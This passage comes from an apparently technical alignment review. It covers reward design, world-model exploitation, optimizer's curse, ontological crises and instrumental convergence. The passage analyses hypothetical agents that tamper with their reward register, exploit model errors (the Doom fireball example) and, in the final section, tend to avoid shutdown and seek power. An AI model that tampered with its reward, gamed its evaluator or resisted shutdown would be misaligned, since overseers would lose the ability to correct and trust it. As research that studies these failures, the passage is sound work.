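Byrnes (2025), in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, focuses more on what happens if the editing never stops. Training matches an agent's desires ever more closely to the reward function, even where the reward function is wrong. Seeking the reward signal is one such case. Finders keepers protects the lamp robot only until it first overwrites the register. The register then reads 10 while the lamp is dark, so the lamp no longer accounts for the reward and the weight on the register starts to grow.

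Stopping the editing before this happens would leave the agent with whatever desires it had at the time, which may depend on the order of its training or even on the random numbers it started with. Byrnes thinks stopping all editing at a fixed time is too crude, and is more interested in preventing particular kinds of update. Agents might also prevent some updates themselves. For example, Byrnes has always avoided cigarettes so as not to get addicted, which keeps the reward from smoking from ever editing the desire to smoke.

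Byrnes's *Reward Function Design* (2025) uses addictive drugs as evidence that a learned value function can overrule a reward function. The reward function would rate the drug highly, but many people avoid it because their learned values rate taking it as bad. Some people with an alcohol problem take a medicine that makes drinking unpleasant, which amounts to changing their reward function to agree with their values. This is good for them, but a designer might not want an agent to change its own reward function. MuZero's search can't plan such a change because it ignores later training.

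Byrnes hypothesizes that the brain learns in roughly this way, so his evidence comes mostly from people. *Reward Function Design* describes a difference between brains and most artificial agents. Suppose an animal's reward function can detect a big spider in view but not one hidden nearby. If reward depended only on what was in view, the animal would get relief by closing its eyes, and would eventually learn that hidden spiders are fine. Byrnes thinks brains avoid this because a learned predictor can itself trigger the bad reward when the animal merely believes a spider is near.

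MuZero and DreamerV3 have no such mechanism. The lamp robot's camera program records a reward of 0 whenever the robot looks away, even if the lamp is lit. With enough training, the reward head will predict 0 for a lit lamp behind the robot. The robot's goal may then be about something in the world, but it is closer to "a lit lamp in front of my camera" than to "a lit lamp". A designer could fix this fault by putting a light sensor on the lamp, but would then have to check what else sets off the sensor.

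Byrnes does not regard goals about the world as safe either. In the essay *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI* (July 2026), Byrnes argues that algorithms that choose actions through reinforcement learning and search would tend to produce ruthless agents if they worked well enough. He considers current large language models mostly outside that category.

### What a latent variable refers to

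We have assumed so far that an item in the robot's model can be about a lamp. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth (2020) asks what this means. People want strangers they will never meet to be happy, which is more than wanting to believe that they are. But "stranger" and "happy" are concepts in a person's model of the world, and such concepts may not correspond to anything real. If someone wants ghosts to be happy, it is unclear what an AI should do for that person, since ghosts don't exist.

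The pointers problem, as Wentworth defines it, is to find out what, if anything, a model's latent variables stand for in the world, and what "standing for" something means. Wentworth is mainly concerned with AI systems meant to help people. In one example, an AI shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. The person ranks worlds low if the news shows mass graves, but doesn't notice unreported killings. The AI may conclude that people prefer massacres to go unreported. A reward head trained on human ratings could make the same mistake, because it learns from people's estimates of how good the world is.

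Suppose one entry in the robot's latent state is high whenever the lamp is lit, the reward head gives that entry a high score, and the entry also goes high for a photograph of the lit lamp. A robot that settles down in front of the photograph may want the lamp to be lit and mistakenly believe that it is, or it may want the image itself. One way to tell is to let the robot find out more, for instance by noticing the edge of the photograph. If the entry then drops and the robot goes back to repairing the lamp, it had made a mistake about the lamp. If the entry stays high, "an image of a lit lamp" better describes what the robot wants.

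Some variables in an agent's model probably refer to things in the world. Wentworth points out that trees form a pattern that recurs in many places, and examining one tree gives information about others, so even an alien with a very different model would have reason to represent trees. By the same argument, a robot that has to predict what it will see is likely to end up with a variable for lamps. The argument applies better to Dreamer, which has to predict its observations, than to MuZero, whose latent states only have to help predict reward, value and policy.

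Behaviour can't settle every case, because an agent's choices depend on its estimates and give no evidence about things it can't affect. No behavioural test of the lamp robot could show whether it cares about a lamp it will never be able to reach. We also can't yet find the right variable by inspecting the model. In a comment on *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes lists finding which latent variables correspond to a human, if any do, among the possible problems for one family of methods that learn people's goals.

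### When the model changes

Even if a variable refers to a lamp now, the agent may later replace the model that contains the variable. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum model with no atoms in it, its goal no longer has a definite meaning. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the set of things that a model contains.

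De Blanc gives the example of an agent in a corridor that it believes has four cells. The agent wants to stand at the right end. It can step left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere between. Then it discovers that the corridor has five cells. To carry its goal over, it needs a map $\phi$ that gives, for each new cell, the probability that it corresponds to each old one. The utility of a new cell is the average of the old cells' utilities, weighted by those probabilities.

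De Blanc looks for a map that lets each model stand in for the other. Let $T_0^x$ and $T_1^x$ be the old and new tables of what happens after action $x$, let $A_0$ and $A_1$ be the tables of what the agent sees in each cell, and let $\psi$ be a map from old cells to new ones. The aim is

$$\psi\, T_0^x\, \phi \approx T_1^x, \qquad \phi\, T_1^x\, \psi \approx T_0^x, \qquad A_0\, \phi \approx A_1, \qquad A_1\, \psi \approx A_0$$

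The left-most condition requires that translating a new cell into the old model, predicting there, and translating back give the same answer as predicting in the new model. A program started from random maps and improved them step by step. The table shows the best result from ten runs. The last column shows the result of applying the same map to a different goal.

| New cell | Matching old cell | Utility if the goal is the right end | Utility if the goal is the second cell |
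|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent still wants to stand at the right end, as one would hope. The new model's middle cell has no single counterpart in the old model, so a goal about the old second cell partly carries over to it. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it is too slow for large models. The method also requires the agent's sensors and actions to stay the same.

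MuZero handles such changes differently because it trains its encoder and reward head together. When the encoder starts to distinguish five cells, the reward loss refits the head to the rewards in the replay buffer, and the right end scores highly again. De Blanc's map preserves the old goal, whereas MuZero's retraining preserves agreement with recorded rewards. The results should be much the same in situations that the agent has met often, but where no reward has been recorded, the loss doesn't keep the score from changing. A photograph of the lamp might score 1 before an update and 0.2 after it, although the robot has learned nothing about photographs. The agent can therefore come to pursue different things in unfamiliar situations while its predictions in familiar ones stay accurate.

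Changes in a single concept can cause similar problems. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* describes a concept as a bundle of associations that shifts as an agent learns. If someone marks "human flourishing" as desirable in an agent's model, the agent may later consider an act that fits only some of those associations, such as talking an unhappy fundamentalist out of their religion. People consult their own reactions to such a case, but the agent has only the associations, and Byrnes expects it to make mistakes that look blatant to us.

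### LeCun's hard-wired cost

If retraining lets a goal drift, a designer might decide not to train the goal. Yann LeCun proposed this in a 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. Byrnes (2023) quotes and replies to the relevant passages in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*.

LeCun's agent has an "intrinsic cost" module, which takes the present or a predicted state of the world and computes a single number for the agent's discomfort. The cost might be high when the battery is nearly empty or the heat is dangerous, and low when a legged robot stands up or people nearby are happy. The agent chooses actions that keep this cost low over the long run. A separate critic learns to estimate future cost, but LeCun wants the intrinsic cost module to be immutable so that the agent's behaviour doesn't collapse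 or drift in a bad direction.

LeCun's design is a useful test case because it replaces the reward head with a fixed cost function of the latent state. No reward arrives from outside, so there is no register to overwrite, and one accidental success at tampering can't retrain the cost function. In this respect the design resembles Hibbard's proposal. But LeCun's paper gives no procedure for writing the function, and Byrnes objects that this is the difficult part.

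Byrnes fills in the missing step to make the objection concrete. People watch video from the robot's camera and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether people nearby are joyful, whether someone is praising the robot and whether anyone is in pain. A network learns to predict a weighted average of these ratings, with pain counting negatively. The designers then freeze the network and put it into the cost module. An AI that strapped people into beds and kept them on heroin, so that they thanked it all day, might get excellent scores.

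The frozen network has to generalise from the rated frames to whatever the agent encounters later, and the critic has to generalise from past costs to the costs of new plans. The agent's search makes errors in either one more likely to matter, because it looks for plans with unusually low cost. Byrnes imagines an AI that enjoys films of happy people, begins to make its own, and discovers that a certain texture in the picture lowers its cost enormously. Byrnes acknowledges that a real agent wouldn't necessarily do this, but the proposal gives no strong reason to think it wouldn't.

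A commenter pointed out that LeCun's cost module takes latent variables as input rather than raw images. Byrnes agreed that this might help the frozen network generalise somewhat better, but thought it would make the rating harder. Latent variables partly reflect how the agent is thinking about a scene. If a person in the scene feels physically well but is distressed, the right rating may depend on which of these the agent is representing, and raters can't easily tell.

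Byrnes then raised a puzzle about the design. The world model keeps learning while the cost stays fixed, which is the problem described earlier for a frozen reward head. Suppose a latent state has two entries, the battery's charge and the number of people nearby, and the cost falls as the charge rises. After more training, the encoder stores the two entries in the opposite order.

| | Entry 1 | Entry 2 | What lowers the fixed cost |
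|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Battery charge | People nearby | A full battery |
| After | People nearby | Battery charge | A crowd |

The new encoder is as accurate as the old one. But the cost module can't adjust to it as the other networks can, so the agent now seeks crowds and lets its battery run down. In MuZero, the reward loss would correct a swap like this, because the predicted rewards would no longer match the recorded ones. LeCun's agent has no recorded reward to compare with, so the critic would learn to predict the wrong cost. Real encoders seldom change this abruptly, but a slow change would have the same effect if it went far enough.

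Another commenter replied that "immutable" need only mean "learning very slowly". Engineers could revise the cost between versions of the agent, and could slow the world model's learning so that the cost and people's understanding of the agent kept up. The commenter suggested that the model's most abstract levels might have to stay nearly fixed for five years at a time. Slower learning would work for the swapped entries, since someone would have time to notice the swap and rewire the cost module. De Blanc's method might also help by translating each new latent state into the old model before the cost module scores it, if anyone could make it fast enough.

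Slow learning has a drawback, though, and LeCun and Byrnes both have in mind agents that come to understand far more than their designers taught them. In December 2025, *We need a field of Reward Function Design* still listed LeCun, along with Richard Sutton and David Silver, among the few researchers who expect the field to return to reinforcement-learning agents, broadly defined. Byrnes rules out stopping such an agent from learning about the world, because it then couldn't get anything important done.

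## Errors of the model as what the agent pursues

In Byrnes's example, the agent pursues a texture in a film because a search for low cost tends to find whatever has the most underestimated cost. A search for high predicted reward likewise tends to find whatever has the most overestimated reward, even if the reward head is well trained and its predictions are too low as often as they are too high.

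### Why the best-looking option is overrated

Suppose the lamp robot can repair the lamp in four ways, each of which earns a reward of 1. Its reward head predicts 0.7, 1.2, 0.9 and 1.4. These predictions average 1.05, which is close to the actual reward. But the robot picks the fourth way because it has the highest predicted reward, and receives 1 rather than 1.4.

In general, let the prediction for option $i$ be $\hat r_i = r_i + e_i$, where $r_i$ is the true reward and the error $e_i$ averages zero. Then

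$$\mathbb E\left[\max_i \hat r_i\right] \;\ge\; \max_i r_i$$

The gap grows with the number of options, an effect known as the optimizer's curse. The table's middle column assumes that every option is really worth 1 and that the errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5.

| Number of options | Average prediction for the best-looking one | Chance that a poor option beats the repair |
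|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 16% |
| 2 | 1.28 | 29% |
| 10 | 1.77 | 82% |
| 100 | 2.25 | over 99.9% |

When the options are equally good, the robot gets less reward than it predicted, but no other choice would have been better. In the last column, a wrong choice does lose reward. The head predicts the repair's reward of 1 exactly, but the other options are unfamiliar places worth 0.5 each, and its predictions for them have errors of the same size as before. The robot usually still repairs the lamp if it considers one such place, but almost never does if it considers a hundred.

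Treating the errors as independent is a simplification. If the head overrated all four repairs by 0.5, the robot's choice among them would not change. The head also tends to make similar errors on similar latent states, so a hundred nearly identical plans give far fewer than a hundred independent chances of a large overestimate.

### Doom without fireballs

*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) gave an early demonstration using part of the video game Doom, in which monsters across a room throw fireballs that the player has to dodge. An agent's score was the number of time steps it survived, up to 2,100, or about a minute. The task counts as solved if the average score over 100 attempts exceeds 750.

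One network compressed each screen image into a latent vector of 64 numbers. A second network learned from 10,000 episodes of random play to predict the next vector and whether the agent would die. An evolutionary algorithm then adjusted a small controller with 1,088 parameters to survive as long as possible inside this model.

In early experiments, the controller found a way of moving that, in some episodes, kept the model's monsters from shooting at all. If a fireball started to form, the controller could make it disappear by moving in a certain way. This doesn't work in the real game. The controller also received the model's internal memory as input, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to giving a player access to the memory of the game engine.

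The researchers then varied the model's temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it draws the next vector.

| Temperature | Steps survived in the model | Steps survived in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |
| Random play | – | 210 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the agents survived almost the full minute in the model but did no better than random play in the real game. The top row, at a temperature of 0.10, is a slightly misleading example of exploitation. At that temperature, the model's monsters never shoot, whatever the agent does, because the model can't switch from futures without a fireball to futures with one. A controller trained there has no danger to avoid, so it can survive without exploiting the model.

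More randomness made the tricks less reliable. At a temperature of 1.15, the model was harder than the game, and the controller achieved its highest real score, 1,092 steps. *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), the conference version, reports the same score. At 1.30, the model was so hard that the controller learned less, although its real scores varied less from one attempt to the next.

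*AI Finds A Way* (2026), which retells the episode, describes the agent as optimising against the quirks of a neural network. Here the quirks were in the events the model predicted. The model had no reward head, since the reward was time alive.

### When a model reverses the order of two policies

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a formal definition of this kind of failure. Let $J_{\mathcal T}(\pi)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ under the transition rule $\mathcal T$. A true rule $\mathcal T$ and a learned rule $\mathcal T'$ are exploitable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

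$$J_{\mathcal T}(\pi) > J_{\mathcal T}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\mathcal T'}(\pi') > J_{\mathcal T'}(\pi)$$

The model's errors change the agent's choice only if they change how the model orders the policies. Suppose a robot can reach its dock by a long route worth 0.81, or try once to get through a door right beside the dock, which is worth the probability that the door opens. If the door opens half the time and the model predicts 90%, the robot tries the door even though the long route is better. If the door opens 85% of the time and the model predicts 100%, the robot still makes the better choice by trying the door.

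The theorems exclude pairs of transition rules that are equivalent, meaning they rank all the policies in the set in the same order, and pairs in which a rule is trivial, meaning it gives every policy the same return. For every other pair, the paper proves that a reversal exists once the set of policies is rich enough. The first result covers the set of all non-stationary policies, which may change their action probabilities from one time step to the next.

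The main result also covers ordinary policies, as long as the set contains an open set, meaning some policy together with every sufficiently small adjustment of its action probabilities. We can picture a policy with two dials, each of which sets one probability. Turning the first dial up a notch adds 3 to the real return and 2 to the return in the model. Turning the second up a notch adds 1 to the real return and 2 in the model. Now turn the first up one notch and the second down two:

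$$\text{real: } 3 - 2 = +1 \qquad\qquad \text{model: } 2 - 4 = -2$$

The new policy is better in reality and worse in the model, so the two policies form a reversed pair. Such a combination exists unless the dials' effects in the model are proportional to their real effects, with a positive constant. The paper proves that if this proportionality holds throughout a small region, the two rules rank all policies alike. The proof uses the fact that expected return is a ratio of polynomials in the action probabilities, so a pattern that holds in a small region must also hold outside it.

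The problem remains even if we consider only good policies, because the theorem also applies to the set of all policies whose return is within some fixed distance of the best. It applies to the set of all nearly deterministic policies as well.

The theorem is less alarming than the paper's title, because it shows only that a reversed pair exists. Training may never encounter that pair, and the policy with the highest return in the model may still be best in reality. If both policies in the pair have a real return within 0.01 of the best, choosing the worse one lowers the return by at most 0.01. A model can also be wrong about the world and still be equivalent. The two-state model of the door leaves out the wall's colour, but for policies that only wait or push and ignore the colour, it predicts every return correctly and so reverses no pair.

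### Reward hacking and finite lists of policies

In 2022, Joar Skalse and colleagues defined reward hacking in the same way, but with two reward functions instead of two transition rules. The two theories agree for sets of policies that contain an open set, but differ when the designer considers only a finite list of policies.

For any such list of policies and any true reward function, there is a different, non-trivial reward function that never reverses the true reward's ranking of the policies, except in a degenerate case that Skalse and colleagues overlooked. This other function might, for example, give the same score to two policies that the true reward ranks differently. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that no such guarantee exists for transition rules.

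The counterexample has two rooms and two buttons. The left button gives a reward of 1 in the first room, and the right button does so in the second. The list contains three policies, ranked here from best to worst: always press the rewarding button, always press the left button, and never press the rewarding button. Every rule for how the robot moves between the rooms produces this ranking, so no rule can rank the policies differently from the true one and still be safe, but no rule can be exploitable either. The lack of a guarantee therefore doesn't mean that exploitation is inevitable on finite lists, and the paper leaves open which lists allow a safe but imperfect model.

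The paper also shows that a wrong reward function, combined with the correct transition rule, could produce any reversal that a wrong transition rule can. Some reversals, however, can come only from a wrong reward function. Suppose that reward depends only on which button the robot presses, and that one policy always presses the left button and another always presses the right. The transition rule then has no effect on either policy's return, so a wrong one cannot reverse their order, but a reward function that rewards the wrong button does.

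The theorems about exploitation hold the reward function fixed, but agents with latent states also have errors in their reward heads. The lamp robot's dynamics function may correctly predict that the robot will end up in the corner of the room, yet its reward head wrongly outputs 3 for being there. Better transition predictions would not correct this error. The theorems also assume finitely many states, whereas a latent state is usually a vector that can vary continuously.

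### How far ahead a model can safely look

A tiny reversal is unlikely to matter, so the paper also defines a version with a threshold. Two transition rules are $\varepsilon$-exploitable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders and the two policies' values differ by more than $\varepsilon$ under each rule.

Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let $h = 1/(1-\gamma)$ be the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps that count. Let $\delta$ be the largest share of probability that the model assigns to the wrong next states, over all states and actions. An error of that size changes any policy's expected return by at most

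$$B = h - \frac{h}{1+(h-1)\,\delta}$$

For a reversal of more than $\varepsilon$ in both directions, the errors for the two policies must add up to more than $2\varepsilon$, so at least one of them must exceed $\varepsilon$. This is impossible if $B \le \varepsilon$. Solving for the horizon gives the longest one with a guarantee, which the paper calls the safe horizon:

$$h_{\max} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\,1+\varepsilon+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+\tfrac{4\varepsilon}{\delta}}\,\right]$$

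Suppose a designer tolerates reversals of up to a tenth of the highest possible return, so $\varepsilon = h/10$.

| Discount factor $\gamma$ | Effective horizon $h$ | Largest $\delta$ with a guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.2% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.11% |
| 0.997 | 333 | 0.033% |

No tighter bound holds in general. For example, a robot might choose between two walkways on which every step earns a reward of 1. One is safe, but on the other the robot has a 1.2% chance per step of falling off for good. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the safe walkway is worth 10 and the slippery one about 9. A model that mistakes each walkway for the other undervalues the safe one and overvalues the slippery one by about 1 each, which is the most that the bound allows.

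MuZero and DreamerV3 both use a discount factor of 0.997. At that discount, the guarantee in the last row applies only if the model misplaces at most about one part in 3,000 of the probability, even for actions the agent has never tried. A learned model is unlikely to be that accurate everywhere, so the guarantee doesn't cover these agents. The actual reversals in a particular model may be much smaller than the bound.

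### How designers limit exploitation

At the start of training, a reward head with random weights predicts arbitrary rewards. Hafner and colleagues noticed that these predictions could be large and delay learning, so they set the output weights of DreamerV3's reward head and critic to zero. All imagined futures then start with the same predicted return, so the actor doesn't learn to pursue states that random weights happen to rate highly. This helps only at the start, because once real rewards arrive, training changes the predictions for unfamiliar states along with those for familiar ones.

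DreamerV3 also keeps a little randomness in its imagined futures. It draws each code from a mixture of 99% the network's output distribution and 1% a uniform distribution. Hafner and colleagues added the uniform part to prevent sudden jumps in the training loss, but it also stops the model from becoming fully deterministic. Ha and Schmidhuber thought deterministic models were easy to exploit.

Another common method subtracts a penalty from the predicted reward where the model is uncertain. If the lamp robot's reward head predicts 3 for the corner and the penalty there is 2.5, the corner scores 0.5 and the robot repairs the lamp. But the robot would also avoid an unfamiliar place that really was worth 3. And if uncertainty is measured by how much several copies of the model disagree, a mistake they all share is not penalized.

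Dreamer 4's behavioural prior penalises actions that human players rarely take. The penalty applies to each step separately, so it does little to discourage an unusual path made of ordinary actions. Suppose a path to a wrongly rewarded scene has ten steps, and the prior gives the action needed at each step a probability of one half. A player would follow the whole path only about once in a thousand attempts, but the penalty at each step would be small.

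These methods keep the agent away from errors without correcting them. Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026), in *RENEW*, propose repairing the model with human judgements. A person compares two imagined clips, $\sigma^0$ and $\sigma^1$, and picks the more physically realistic one. If $\ell(\sigma)$ is the log-probability that the model gives to the events in a clip, training assumes that

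$$P(\sigma^0 \text{ preferred}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\ell(\sigma^0)-\ell(\sigma^1))}}$$

and adjusts the model to make the person's choices more probable. Say that in one clip an agent crosses a maze in three steps by passing through a wall, and in the other it walks round in seven. If the log-probabilities are −1 and −3, the formula gives the realistic clip only a 12% chance of being preferred. The person picks it anyway, and training shifts probability towards walking round. The question has to be about realism. A person asked which agent did better at the task might choose the one that went through the wall.

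This kind of feedback carries little information. Models trained from scratch needed about a million comparisons to reach errors similar to those from 1,000 recorded transitions, even though a program that knew the true outcomes made the comparisons. RENEW therefore starts from a trained model and concentrates the comparisons on situations where several copies of it disagree. The table shows the percentage of maze transitions that the models predicted correctly after 1,600 comparisons.

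| Maze | Before repair | Comparisons spread evenly | RENEW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5×5 | 83.8% | 89.7% | 96.5% |
| 10×10 | 87.6% | 93.2% | 97.2% |
| 15×15 | 87.8% | 92.3% | 94.4% |
| 20×20 | 87.9% | 93.2% | 94.9% |

In Sokoban, evenly spread comparisons made the trained model worse, while RENEW improved it. However, these results measure only prediction accuracy. At 97.2% accuracy, about one transition in 36 is still wrong, and a planner may need only one remaining error to exploit, such as a hole in a wall. RENEW also repairs only the dynamics. In an imagined clip of the lamp robot walking to its corner, every movement is realistic, so a person would have nothing to correct and the reward head would keep predicting a reward of 3.

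### Pursuing an error and valuing it

The controller in Doom moved as if to put out fireballs, but it did not represent the fact that its model was wrong. When the lamp robot goes to the corner, it is likewise pursuing a state of affairs that it overrates, not the error in its prediction. If the designers started giving a reward of 3 there, the prediction would become correct and the robot would behave in the same way.

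An agent can pursue its model's errors for their own sake if its designers reward it for finding them. Ha and Schmidhuber suggest reversing the sign of the model's loss, so that an agent in the real environment gets reward wherever the model predicts badly. The agent then collects data the model lacks, and a place stops giving reward once the model has learned to predict it.

Whether the ordinary lamp robot keeps going to the corner depends largely on whether training continues. Suppose the robot goes there and receives 0, and each update on this event moves the prediction, which starts at 3, a tenth of the remaining distance towards 0. After 11 updates the prediction is 0.94, which is less than the 1 for repairing the lamp, so the robot stops going. It is natural to say that the robot was mistaken about the corner and found out, but one could also say that training changed what it wanted.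 Nothing in MuZero's training distinguishes the two, and the distinction matters little here because the robot stops going to the corner either way.

New data correct the reward head only if the robot reaches the corner. If the corner is behind a locked door, the robot may learn that the door doesn't open and give up, but the reward head still has no evidence about the corner, so the robot may set off again when someone leaves the door open. Even after the reward head is corrected, an agent trained like DreamerV3 keeps heading for the corner until its actor has been trained with the corrected head.

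Designers may stop all training after deployment, and Dreamer 4's reward head gets no new data even during imagination training. The behavior of a planning robot with fixed weights then depends on where its model is wrong.

| What the head scores at 3 | What the robot does |
|---|---|
| Only the latent state that the dynamics function predicts for the corner | Walks there, encodes what it sees, and turns back to the lamp; it may later set off again |
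| The latent state that the encoder computes in the corner itself | Walks there and stays |

The robot in the first row is mistaken about the corner. It changes its plan once it sees the corner, so its choices don't aim at being there. The robot in the second row stays even after it has seen the corner and has the lamp within reach. By the test this report uses for what an agent values, it values that latent state, or the corner as it appears in that state, even though the preference began as a fitting error.

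### Agents built to maximise an evaluator's output

The robot ended up staying in its corner by accident. Turner and Baker (2022) argue in *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs* that some designs make this kind of result almost certain. In these designs, one part of an agent proposes plans with the sole aim of getting a high evaluation from another part.

In their example, a mother wants her son to work hard. She could raise a child who cares about working hard, or one who cares about making plans that she would rate as hard work. If she has a crush on the gym teacher, she may rate plans a little higher when they involve him, so the second child starts spending time near the gym. As this child gets cleverer, he finds larger flaws in her judgement, until he finds an argument that makes her give an absurdly high rating. The first child has no reason to look for such an argument.

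The evaluator can be a function inside the agent that takes a plan and returns a number, rather than a person or a device that the agent could tamper with. Turner and Baker think that nobody will find an evaluator that withstands a search over all possible plans, even for a goal as simple as making diamonds. They point out that discounting high estimates for unreliability requires correct estimates of how unreliable they are, and a wide search would find the flaws in those estimates too.

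Turner and Baker later clarified that they do not mean someone who thinks of five ways to spend the day and picks the one that sounds most fun. MuZero is harder to classify. Its search in Atari ranks futures only by predicted return, which fits their description, but it uses predicted return as a criterion and does not aim to raise it by every available means. Using it as a criterion is enough to produce the optimizer's curse, so the figures in the first table hold for any agent that picks the highest of many noisy predictions. This includes a child who sincerely cares about hard work and compares a thousand plans by how much hard work they seem to involve.

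Turner replies, in the discussion under the essay, that sensible agents don't compare a thousand plans. Turner usually considers three at most, and expects an agent that can think about its own thinking to avoid plans it would overrate. Another participant adds that such an agent would foresee that generating plans by brute force will probably lead it to choose one it overrates, and would use another method. MuZero can't do this, because its search evaluates actions in the game, not its own way of searching. Its policy network gives it some of the same protection by keeping the search near familiar actions, as He and colleagues found.

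A critic in the same discussion doubts that considering fewer plans is enough, because people also consider few plans and still talk themselves into cults and strange ideologies. The critic adds that an AI as capable as a whole society might have to search as much as that society does. Turner accepts that dangerous ideas may be more common than the essay assumed, but maintains that an agent that tries to avoid them is much better off than one that looks for them.

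Another objection is that real planners choose by something like a softmax instead of simply taking the maximum, because their estimates are uncertain. A softmax gives each option a probability proportional to the exponential of its score. This makes little difference when the error is large. With scores of 3 for the corner and 1 for the lamp, a robot using a standard softmax still goes to the corner 88% of the time.

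One commenter thought planning might be too useful to give up, in which case people would have to learn to do it safely. Turner replied that planning itself is fine and that the objection is to aiming at evaluations. A comment on *Some of my disagreements with List of Lethalities* argues that optimising against a learned reward function is the only way to make progress when there is no existing behaviour to copy and the agent can't practise enough in the real environment to learn from true rewards. Dreamer 4 was partly in this position because it couldn't practise in the real game, and training against its reward head improved its results there.

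## What follows for instrumental convergence

The lamp robot may pursue a lit lamp, a high number in its register, or a corner that its reward head overrates. It can't pursue any of these once it is switched off, so it seems to have a reason to resist shutdown whatever it values. But the full argument for instrumental convergence needs further premises, which hold to different degrees for the three kinds of agent.

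### Five premises

The argument applies to an agent if:

1. the agent ranks outcomes and chooses its actions for their sake;
2. the outcomes are states of the world, as opposed to whole histories or the agent's own internals;
3. most rankings of those states favour survival, resources and open options;
4. the agent's model represents these options and the things that could remove them;
5. its planning reaches far enough ahead for them to affect its choice.

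In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes the last premise part of the hypothesis. He attributes the incentive to gain power only to intelligent, strategic agents that do suitable kinds of planning.

The first premise can fail if an agent cares about its actions themselves. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, call an objective consequentialist if it scores only outcomes, and deontological if it scores actions directly, as when a program learns to imitate people. MuZero's reward head takes both a latent state and an action as input, so it can score outcomes or actions. If it had learned to output −5 for taping over an off switch, the search would count that penalty against the act no matter what followed. Tarsney suggests that if we know nothing about an agent's preferences, an aversion to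 seeking power is no more likely than an attraction to it. But if designers penalised taping over the switch in training, we know something about the agent's preferences.

Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that the thesis also needs an account of what it is to promote a goal, and doubts that the existing accounts support the dangerous version. The search in a planner like MuZero at least has a definite criterion, since an action scores better if it raises the predicted return. But this means that how well an action scores depends on the prediction.

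### Counting reward functions

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a version of the third premise in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. The proof assumes that the agent follows an optimal policy in a Markov decision process with finitely many states, and that its reward depends only on the state. Alex Turner, the lead author, later argued that trained agents need not seek reward.

Suppose a robot in a hallway can shut down or stay on. If it stays on, it can settle in the workshop, the kitchen or the garden. If it shuts down, it stays off. Draw a reward for each of these four end states independently from the same continuous distribution, so that ties have probability zero, and let the robot care only about where it ends up. Each end state is equally likely to have the highest reward, so

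$$P(\text{staying on is best}) = \tfrac{3}{4}$$

The theorem replaces random draws with shuffling. The rewards 9, 5, 2 and 0 can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the 9 in 6 of them, and staying on is best in the other 18.

For the general statement, let $d(s)$ be the share of its time that the agent spends in state $s$ in the long run. Its average reward is then $\sum_s d(s)R(s)$. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two sets of such long-run patterns. Suppose $D$ contains a copy of $D'$ once we swap the names of some states, and no other pattern worth considering shares a state with either set. Then for every reward function $R$,

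$$\#\{R' : \text{a best pattern is in } D,\ \text{none in } D'\} \;\ge\; \#\{R' : \text{a best pattern is in } D',\ \text{none in } D\}$$

where $R'$ runs over all the reward functions we can make by shuffling $R$'s rewards among the states. In the hallway, $D$ has one pattern for each room and $D'$ has only "off". A related result covers every discount factor, but there the larger set of options has to copy the smaller one step for step, including the timing.

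Turner and colleagues also define the power of a state as the average, over many reward functions, of the best return available from it, leaving out the reward for being there already:

$$\text{POWER}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb E_R\left[V^*_R(s) - R(s)\right]$$

If rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the junction where the robot can pick any of the three rooms has a power of 0.75, the expected maximum of three draws. The off state has a power of 0.5.

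The theorem is about where an optimal agent ends up, so it doesn't rule out a detour or a pause on the way. It also isn't about resources. Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents.

### When the encoder merges the options

The count of 3 to 1 includes only states the robot can tell apart. Suppose its encoder gives the workshop, the kitchen and the garden the same latent state, which value equivalence permits if the difference between them has never mattered to any policy the robot followed. The reward head then outputs one number for all three rooms and another for being off. If those two numbers are independent draws from the same distribution, staying on is best with probability 1/2.

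In general, if the encoder distinguishes $k$ ways of ending up on and $m$ ways of ending up off, the probability is $k/(k+m)$.

| Distinct latent states with the robot on | Distinct latent states with it off | Probability that staying on is best |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 3/4 |
| 2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 3 | 1/4 |

In the last two rows, the robot can choose to be off on its dock, in a cupboard or on a bench, and its model represents these as different outcomes. Thorstad bases an objection on this possibility, replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave and in which it does only harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has enough states, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Either we could make agents safe by telling them about Dreamland, or a sensible agent would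 see that Dreamland's states are all much alike. But if similar states shouldn't count separately, Thorstad argues, the original counting argument that most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown is also in doubt.

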